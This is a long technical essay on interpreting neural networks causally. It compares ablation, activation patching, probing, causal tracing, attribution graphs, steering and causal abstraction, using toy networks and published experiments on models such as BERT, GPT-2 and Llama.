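Sometimes neither effect reveals a neuron's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a toy network in which two neurons each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. When the input is 1, ablating one neuron has no total or direct effect, because the other is still active. The neurons are like the lightning and the match in the forest fire. An investigator who ablated each neuron separately might conclude that neither mattered. One who kept either neuron and ablated the other would find that the remaining neuron was enough. The investigator can confirm that either neuron alone can produce the output by setting each to 1 separately when the input is 0.

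### What to put in a component's place

If we fix h₁ at a value c other than zero, network B outputs c, and network A outputs c + ReLU(x − c), which is the larger of x and c. Lowering h₁ below its normal value therefore never changes A's output when x is positive, but raising it always does.

Some researchers replace an activation with its average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled than using 0, which usually has no special meaning for a component. Suppose that half of A's inputs are 1 and half are 3, so that the average of h₁ is 2. Setting h₁ to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2 when x is 1, but leaves it at 3 when x is 3. Zero ablation alone would have shown no total effect for either input.

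In activation patching, the replacement value comes from running the same network on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. A researcher first runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its activations. The second run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to produce the other answer.

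Patching is more selective than ablation. A component may encode that the sentence is in English, that it is about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablating the component could remove all of this information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between two prompts affects only what differs between them. To find where a model represents the language of the prompt, a researcher could patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead of an English one about another landmark.

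They also warn that patching in one direction may give a different result from patching in the other. In network A, if we take h₁ = 3 from the run with x = 3 and put it into the run with x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 3, matching the other run's output. Conversely, if we put h₁ = 1 into the run with x = 3, the output stays at 3. In A, h₁ = 3 is therefore sufficient to produce an output of 3 but not necessary to keep it there, while in B it is both sufficient and necessary.

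### Rules that run in one direction

The layer-by-layer equations gave the right answer to each of these questions, but only because we treated them as rules for calculating the left side from the right. In ordinary algebra, we may replace any expression with one that is equal to it. Since h₁ = ReLU(x), we can rewrite A's second equation as

h₂ = ReLU(x − ReLU(x)),

which is 0 for every x. The three equations of A therefore have exactly the same solutions as those of B with its idle second neuron. Read as symmetric equations, they describe the same network.

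We also can't use symmetric equations to predict the effect of an ablation. If we add h₁ = 0 to A's equations while x is 1, we get a contradiction, because the first equation requires h₁ to be 1. If we let x change instead, we find that x must have been 0 or less and that y is 0. To predict the effect correctly, we have to delete the rule for h₁, keep the other two, and apply them to a combination of values that never occurs when the network runs normally.

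*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) marks the direction with :=, the assignment symbol in some programming languages, instead of an arrow. Cartwright's doubt about whether people can replace one rule without disturbing the others hardly arises here, since a researcher can overwrite one activation in the computer's memory without changing any weights.

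This result supports much of Clifford and Mach's view. Anyone who carries out the rules in order can work out the total and direct effects of any ablation without using the word "cause". There is no further connection between h₁ and y to discover, and no hidden power in the neuron. McGrath and colleagues write that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The compute graph is the plan of which values the computer calculates from which others.

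But it also partly supports their critics. Mach held that a law has no more real value than all the facts that fall under it. If those facts cover only normal running, A and B share them all. Their rules differ only about cases such as x = 1 with h₁ = 0, which never happen unless somebody interferes. So an eliminativist who relies on the rules must accept that they cover more than what actually happens. Mach seems to have accepted this for Galileo's laws, so he could not consistently dismiss questions about what would have happened.

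The direction of the rules comes from the order in which the computer carries them out. Suppose optimization software detected that h₂ is always 0 and deleted it. A's outputs would stay the same, but ablating h₁ would now make the output 0. The causal claim about h₁ is about the calculation the computer actually performs, not the function it computes.

An eliminativist could describe the chip at a lower level, using the symmetric laws of physics, but as with the lamps, those laws don't specify which states to compare.

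### Complete equations and human understanding

The equations so far have been short, but the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied has about 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Someone who read one parameter per second, nonstop, would finish in about 220 years and would probably not understand any better why the model completes one sentence with "Paris" and another with "Rome".

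Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. People understand this code and teach it to students. After training, they also have every weight and can inspect any step, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Networks have become much larger since then, and Barez and colleagues still write that we do not understand how these networks work.

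Lillicrap and Kording thought compactness was the missing ingredient. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, although many people have written books of advice. A network that recognises objects has the same problem because the world is full of particulars. For example, no general principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them.

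They also rejected a comparison with gases. Pressure and temperature can summarise the motions of countless atoms because the atoms are interchangeable, but brain cells, they argued, are not. Neurons in a trained network are not interchangeable either, since each has its own weights, so an equation as short as pV = 100 should not be expected to describe everything a language model does.

Mach would have recognised the difficulty. He thought that with enough time people could solve any mathematical problem by direct counting, and by his standard of economy, 7 billion weights are more like a full table of data on falling bodies than the formula that replaces it. The difficulty is more serious for Clifford's account of explanation, which requires only that the parts of a description be familiar, since multiplying and adding are very familiar. He could reply that the arrangement of the steps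 is unfamiliar, but he would then have to accept that an exact answer to "What is it precisely that does happen?" can leave a person without an explanation, even when every step in the answer is easy.

A computer can still use the equations to calculate the answer to any question about an ablation. This may be enough for predicting and for choosing interventions, but people need something much shorter to understand the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally follow a model only if it has at most a handful of interacting parts.

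Lillicrap and Kording doubted that any description of that size could recognise images or play Go. They may be right, but explaining one output doesn't require a description that could replace the network. A researcher who wants to know why a model answered "Paris" can ignore what it has learned about balloons. Causal claims about a few components are short because they leave out such irrelevant knowledge. If Mach was right that causes and effects lose their importance as an event becomes familiar, these claims will remain important for large networks, because nobody will become familiar with billions of weights.

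However, leaving parts of a network out of its description is risky, even when they seem to do nothing. Omitting h₂ from the description of network A because it is always 0 would give a description of network B.

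## What experiments on language models show about internal components

Researchers studying a large language model usually pick out a few components and describe what information each one carries, such as a word's part of speech or the city where a landmark stands. They can then change a component and compare the result with what they expected from the description. When the two disagree, it is usually because they used one kind of dependence description where they needed another. The network's equations are still correct, since the computer was following them the whole time.

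### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations are associated with the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model also uses what a probe can read. They studied BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They trained a probe to read a property from BERT's last layer, deleted the direction that the probe relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. Then they counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

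With nothing deleted, BERT got about 94% of the words right. (This is high because the words themselves were visible.) After the deletions, the results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right without the property | Words right after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
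| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe correctly identified whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting this information from BERT didn't make it any worse at predicting words. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered its accuracy by 32 points, whereas random deletions lowered it by about 4. The figures for grammatical relations are weaker evidence, because deleting this information meant removing 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

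Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as in most of BERT's training. A probe could still find the ends of phrases 83% of the time, but deleting this information now lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random deletions. So BERT used the information slightly in this task and not at all in the earlier one, even though the probes were equally accurate in both.

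*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a similar mismatch in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after removing the attention heads that mattered most to each property. But this took out 96 of the model's 144 heads, which probably destroyed other information too.

A probe measures only an association, so it doesn't reliably predict the effects of interventions. For the same reason, a record of activations wasn't enough to tell network A from network B.

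### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method that uses interventions from the start to find where a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A model gives "Seattle" a 92% probability of coming next, but adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again but restores the normal activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations contained information about the fact.

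Meng and colleagues used the average tracing results to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, which was false in these tests. Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicted the success of such edits for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

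At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing located there. Across nine layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that nearly every edit worked. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict. But the high success rate is also evidence against the assumption that people must change a fact where the model stores it, because edits at other layers changed many facts that tracing had placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

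This failure differs from that of the probes, because causal tracing is an intervention. But restoring an activation in a corrupted run is a different intervention from rewriting a weight in a normal one, so a correct statement about one needn't hold for the other. Hase and colleagues supported this explanation by designing an editing task that resembled tracing, in which the input was noisy and the edit had to bring back the correct answer. On this task, tracing predicted editing success to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered much more.

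### Heads that take over after an ablation

Ablation can also mislead by making an important component seem to do nothing. The best-known case involves GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads do this. In their account, as described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether to ignore the first name or the second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name.

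Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which do little in normal use but began to copy the name when the researchers ablated the heads that usually copy it. McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in a larger model.

As in network A, the total effect of ablating the copying heads therefore understates what they normally contribute. The network's full equations predict the takeover, but a description that includes only the heads at work in normal use predicts more damage than the ablation causes.

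### A patch that works through an idle pathway

The experiments by Makelov and colleagues concern the opposite error. A patch may change the output exactly as expected although the network doesn't normally use the direction that the researcher patched. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y by way of three hidden values:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output y. h₁ has no effect on y, and h₂ is always 0, although changing it would change y. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 3. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone leaves y at 1. But we can also patch along a diagonal direction, replacing the sum of h₁ and h₂ and keeping their difference. The sum goes from 1 to 3 while the difference stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ becomes 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if x had been 3, because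 the patch has used the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

The researchers looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful patch would make the model output John instead of Mary. Without a patch, the odds favoured Mary by about 33 to 1. They measured the share of this preference, in log odds, that a patch removed.

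Patching the trained direction among the neurons of layer 8 removed 47% of the preference. Replacing the activations of all those neurons instead strengthened it by 8%. The researchers then split the direction into two parts. Patching the part that no later step can read had no effect, and patching the other part removed only 13.5% of the preference. As in the small network, most of the effect required both parts together.

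Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. Makelov and colleagues had themselves pointed out that, in their small example, the difference between normal and idle directions depends on the axes used to describe the three hidden values. With rotated axes, the diagonal direction looks like the normal pathway. They answered this difficulty by arguing that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model, such as the neurons of one layer and the residual stream. This is reasonable, since the model computes those parts in separate steps, but it makes the distinction between normal and idle directions depend on how engineers divided up the calculation.

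### Parts that do more than the whole

Makelov and colleagues also presented a direction in the residual stream, which they considered a success. Patching along it removed 141% of the model's preference for Mary, so the model on average preferred John. But replacing the entire residual stream at that point removed only 124%.

The small network shows that a partial replacement can change the output more than a full one. Replacing all three hidden values raises y from 1 to 3. If we replace only their sum and keep the differences between them, the sum goes from 2 to 6, so each value rises by 4/3 and y becomes 2 × 4/3 + 7/3 = 5. This patch leaves out the change in the differences, which would have lowered y by 2.

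Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, in any network, the effect of a small change in the activations approximately equals the sum of the effects of the change's perpendicular parts. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole change only if the rest of the change has an opposite effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a single direction in a language model's internal activations can change the output far more than replacing the whole input does. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, had to choose between words such as "great" and "terrible" after a film review. Patching a direction found by distributed alignment search, just before the output, shifted the choice three times as far as replacing the whole review did. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training keeps rewarding a direction for making the target word more likely, even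 after the patch has more effect than replacing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded the direction for matching the effect of replacing the input, the result came close to that effect in all fourteen models they tested.

Deeper inside the networks, the usual training also found directions with a clear effect at places where replacing the whole state had no detectable effect. CausalGym, a benchmark from 2024, ranks methods by how strongly their patches change the output. Distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high on it as patching the whole state, partly because it is trained to change the output.

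The statements about these interventions are still true, because patching along such a direction does produce the larger effect. But it is a mistake to infer that the network relies on that direction when nobody patches it.

### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares methods on the same models and tasks. In its first part, a method has to pick out the connections that matter for a task. The benchmark keeps those connections, replaces the values of the others with values from a different input, and measures how far the model's behaviour departs from normal. A score of 0 is perfect, and choosing connections at random scores about 0.7.

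One of the best methods estimates the effect of each connection from how fast the output would change if the connection changed slightly. On the sentences about Mary and John, it scored 0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.02 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where lower is better. On difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, it scored 0.22. Another method uses no interventions and measures the similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads. This is closer to an association, and it scored 0.42 and 0.69 on the sentences in the two small models. It usually beat random choice, but in Llama it scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for random choice.

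A method that patches every connection separately and measures the exact effect scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as with the two neurons that each copied the input. Correct directed claims about single components can therefore still give the wrong answer about a group of them.

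The second part of the benchmark tests whether a model contains a particular concept. For example, a model that adds the way children learn to at school would carry a 1 when it adds 17 and 25. If a researcher patches in the carry value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama, the best method got the predicted answer 54% of the time on average and 65% at the best layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the results were no better than chance. The models may not carry a 1 at all, or they may represent it in a way that these methods can't find.

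The benchmark gave better results for multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues proposed that a model first works out the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. With the position patched, Llama gave the letter they predicted 77% of the time on average and 91% at the best layer.

Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers developed them because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. But the features were generally no better than neurons in these tests. When the task was to change the continent that Llama assigned to a city, neurons scored 68%, features 64% and distributed alignment search 75%. Half the tests required the patch to leave the answer unchanged, so a method could not score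 high just by having a large effect.

The benchmark drops every example the model gets wrong, so it can't show whether these descriptions explain a model's errors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods, which can look for more complicated patterns than straight directions, later did substantially better at finding concepts. That is encouraging, but a more flexible method can also more easily construct a concept the model doesn't use.

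### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Anthropic's attribution graphs are meant to describe the steps behind a single answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a substitute for a model's neurons in which only a few features are active at a time. The graph for a prompt shows which features were active and how strongly each one affected the others and the output. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

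With 10 million features, the substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the features miss as a fixed correction, so that the output matches exactly. But an exact match in the normal run doesn't guarantee that the two will respond the same way to an intervention, just as it didn't for networks A and B.

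The researchers therefore checked the graphs by intervening on the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and measured the change in later ones. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, where 1 would mean the same order. They also disturbed the original model and the substitute in the same way and compared how the disturbance spread. One layer later, the two changes pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

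In one case study, they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. According to the graph, some features work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This seems to fit the graph, since adding the remaining 9 to itself gives a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

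These checks are also easier to pass than they look. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, which almost guarantees that a feature will have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, so only the effects further along test the graph. The researchers also tended to choose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often did not change the answer, so they set it to the negative of its normal value.

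Fixed attention patterns limit what the graphs can explain. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Corrections can also limit them. When Claude refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly everything in the relevant part of the graph was correction, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

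How much a graph explains depends on the measure used. In one example, features accounted for 80% of the influence by a measure that gives partial credit and 61% by a stricter one. Researchers also remove most of each graph to make it readable, which typically cuts the number of features and other items by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by about 20%. The resulting description is much shorter than the full equations but less accurate.

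### Predicting the effect of ablation and steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, usually to make some behaviour more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts it with ablation. If ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the conditions of the test. If steering produces the behaviour, the feature can be sufficient in that context, but the intervention may have bypassed the steps that normally activate the feature.

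Some descriptions do predict what an ablation will do. *LangFIR* (2026) identified features in Llama 3.1 8B that are specific to one language. Removing the top two Polish features in each layer made the model worse at predicting Polish text and had much less effect on other languages. Results were similar for German and Portuguese, and somewhat weaker for Chinese in the later layers. The researchers tested the model on different sentences from those they had used to find the features. The association between features and languages correctly predicted the effect of the intervention, but nobody could have known that it would without trying the intervention.

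For narrower behaviours, ablating one feature may have little effect because other features produce the same behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an assistant's personas, therefore steers features in both directions. It counts an effect only if it appears both when the model always picks its most likely word and when it picks with some randomness. Because the steering strength is set by a rule of thumb, the study draws conclusions from the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size.

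Labels for features are often too broad to give precise predictions. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say 'during'" would therefore fit several features that each cover only some contexts. When they labelled features from example texts alone, they also mistook a feature that responds to adding 6 and 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the broader label also fits 37 + 58.

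Steering a model with features doesn't always work well, even when the features' labels are plausible. Mueller and colleagues point out that in AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, sparse autoencoders performed poorly compared with simple methods.

### States that a network never reaches in use

Many of these interventions put a network into states it never reaches on its own, so they may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared normal activations with those produced by three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search. All three moved the activations away from their normal distribution.

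One reply, which Mueller and colleagues repeat from earlier work, is that patching uses values that the component actually has for some input. This is an advantage over setting an activation to zero or adding noise. But a normal value can still form an abnormal combination with the values around it. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons, plotted as points, fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

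Many claims are unaffected when an experiment pushes activations outside their normal range, as long as later steps ignore the difference, for example because they respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the difference matters. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the researchers added the average difference between the classes to the activations for two B inputs. The network answered A both times, which looks like a success, but for one of the inputs the answer came entirely from a neuron that is inactive for every normal input of either class. They also showed that the same change in a slightly larger network could produce a third answer in some contexts and go unnoticed in others.

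As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalised distributed alignment search for producing abnormal activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to normal without making the patches less accurate. In a simpler artificial task, the average gap fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions also worked better on classes that the search had not seen. The researchers stress that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating a normally inactive pathway but don't remove it.

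The objection can't justify rejecting every unusual state, because networks A and B gave different outputs only in states that never occur unless somebody interferes.

An unnatural state doesn't matter to an engineer who plans to delete a head and wants to know what will happen. But someone who wants to know how the model normally produces "Paris" has to show that the patch worked through steps that are active when nobody intervenes. Grant and colleagues recommend checking for neurons that become active only after a patch, and repeating the patch in different contexts. Nobody can try every context, so a successful patch remains stronger evidence about what a component can do than about what it does in normal use.

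## Whether a network has one correct causal description

Patching a component shows what that component can do, but researchers usually want to know what procedure the whole network follows. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and its answers would be the same either way. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a description of the network's procedure is correct. Roughly, the description has to predict what happens when somebody intervenes on the network. This test is much stricter than predicting the network's answers, but several descriptions of the same network can still pass it.

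### Add the first two, then the third

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The researcher begins by writing the hypothesis as a few directed equations, known as the high-level model:

S ← x + y

total ← S + z

Next, the researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S. The last step is to use activation patching there and compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. Suppose the network is running on 1, 2 and 3, and we replace the activation at the chosen place with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. In the high-level model, S changes from 3 to 9, so the total should be 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes this test if the network outputs 12, and it has to pass for every pair of inputs.

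We can check this by hand for two tiny networks, leaving out ReLU. Network C has

p = x + y, q = z, output = p + q.

If we replace p with 9, the output is 12, and the prediction is also right for every other pair of inputs. Network D has

p = x, q = y + z, output = p + q.

Replacing p with its value from the other run now gives 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12. The prediction is right only when both inputs have the same y, which happens for one pair in ten if the numbers are random digits. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of these interventions for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. This accuracy is 100% for C and 10% for D, although both networks always add correctly.

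Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition using two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the high-level model. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the model. For every intervention that ω covers,

τ(network after i) = model after ω(i).

In network C, τ maps p to S, and ω turns "set p to 9" into "set S to 9". The high-level model may leave components out, merge several into one, or treat many values as the same. For example, the neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) are both 0 only when a equals b, so a model can replace the pair with a single yes-or-no variable for whether a equals b.

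Trained networks rarely fit this neatly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without mistakes. They could find x, y and z separately in the first four layers, and only the complete sum by layer 11. In the layers between, a description in which the network adds x and y first fitted better than the other two orders, but only partly. It probably fitted better because GPT-2 can use x when it processes y but can't use z, which comes later.

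A model whose only intermediate quantity was the complete sum fitted the network perfectly at every layer. But it is almost uninformative because it leaves out how the network arrives at the sum. Pîslar and colleagues therefore proposed using different high-level models for different inputs, with no intermediate steps for inputs that none of the models fit. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the explanation became.

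### Neurons or directions

Network E also adds three numbers:

h₁ = x + y + z

h₂ = x + y − z

output = h₁

Neuron by neuron, E adds all three numbers in one step, and h₂ does not affect the output. On the input 1, 2, 3, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 0. On the input 4, 5, 6, h₁ is 15 and h₂ is 3. Patching h₁ from the second input into the first changes the output from 6 to 15, while patching h₂ leaves it at 6, so neither neuron behaves like S.

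But half the sum of the two neurons is x + y, and half their difference is z. We can patch the half-sum from 3 to 9 while keeping the half-difference at 3. Then h₁ becomes 12 and h₂ becomes 6, so the output is 12. This works for every pair of inputs. E is network C in different coordinates, since h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q. Whether E adds in one step or two depends on whether we count neurons or directions as its components.

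Researchers usually allow directions in activation space because they can match steps of a procedure that no group of neurons matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs count as "same". An obvious procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results. No groups of neurons corresponded to these steps, but distributed alignment search found a rotation that revealed directions that did. Geiger and colleagues accept that, as a consequence, a network implements a procedure only relative to the kinds of translation we allow.

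### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing descriptions of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 readings in all. In a second search, they started from two procedures for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps perfectly under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches, including some for each procedure.

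Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches for whole procedures from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

Some of this variety is less troubling than it looks. One neuron can count as two different gates because its activation has more than two values. Suppose a network has the neurons

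r = ReLU(x − y), s = ReLU(y − x), t = x + y,

and outputs 1 if 2r + 2s + t is greater than 2.5. This computes XOR. The neuron t can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", t is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. Both readings are consistent with the output on all four inputs.

We can distinguish these readings by intervening on t. When x is 1 and y is 0, the output is 1. If we replace t with its value from the run where both inputs are 0, the sum falls from 3 to 2 and the output becomes 0. On the AND reading, t is false both before and after the change, so the output should have stayed the same. Méloux and colleagues checked the gates in their circuits against activations on ordinary XOR inputs, so interventions might well eliminate many of the 45,500 readings.

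The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed interchange interventions. But two matches for the same procedure in different places can both be right, since a later layer may carry a copy of what an earlier layer computed. The serious cases are networks that perfectly match two different procedures.

### Maps that do the network's work

A network that can't do a task should fail a test of whether it follows a procedure for that task. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues compared two networks on difficult logical inferences. One, based on BERT, got 88% right, and its activations partly fitted the procedure that had generated the correct answers. The other got 46% right, and its activations didn't fit the procedure.

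In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this contrast depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. An alignment map is a reversible rule that rewrites a network's activations as new quantities, which researchers then intervene on. The rotation from E to C is a simple alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, if researchers allow any reversible map, every procedure for a task perfectly matches every network that solves the task.

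The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. The activations then identify the input, so the map can act as a lookup table. For each state, the table gives whatever intermediate value the procedure requires. After an interchange, it gives a state that makes the network produce the required output. With such a table, one could "find" y + z in a network as easily as x + y. This would fail if the only hidden value were x + y + z, because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 4 both give 6 but have different values of x + y. The theorem also assumes that each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

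The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also tested networks that do not. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with training snapshots, on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary an apple. The high-level model has one intermediate quantity, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to complete the sentences. Yet when the map was a multi-layer neural network, the procedure perfectly matched the high-level model to language models of every size with random weights, before any training.

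Random weights don't contain a procedure for choosing names, so the map must have supplied it. Sutter and colleagues saw the same effect during training. The largest model started to get the sentences right at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. With a rotation, the match improved roughly as the model's performance did.

On the task of comparing two pairs, one procedure was harder to impose in practice. It copies the first object and does everything else in one step, and agreement with it stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it can be found, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

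### Restricting the maps

The most obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which rewrite activations as weighted sums. These maps are too simple to compute the answer themselves, and a network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use the information they extract. Much current work follows this rule. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model handles cyclic concepts, obtains a feature's value by projecting the activations onto a line.

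But networks may not store everything this way. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern rather than its direction. They knew of no intermediate quantity that a large pretrained language model had been shown to store non-linearly, so the restriction is reasonable but not certain to hold.

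Linear maps can also find things that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the absurd hypothesis that a model uses a singular verb after "the man next to the counter" and a plural verb after "the woman next to the counter". The researchers allowed a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the new quantities. In a billion-parameter Pythia model, this was enough to find a patch that moved the verb towards the plural when they replaced a man with a woman.

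The patch worked by joining two unrelated directions. One direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and changing the other affects whether the verb is singular or plural. The map shifted the activations along the second direction according to their difference along the first. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can always produce one if the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

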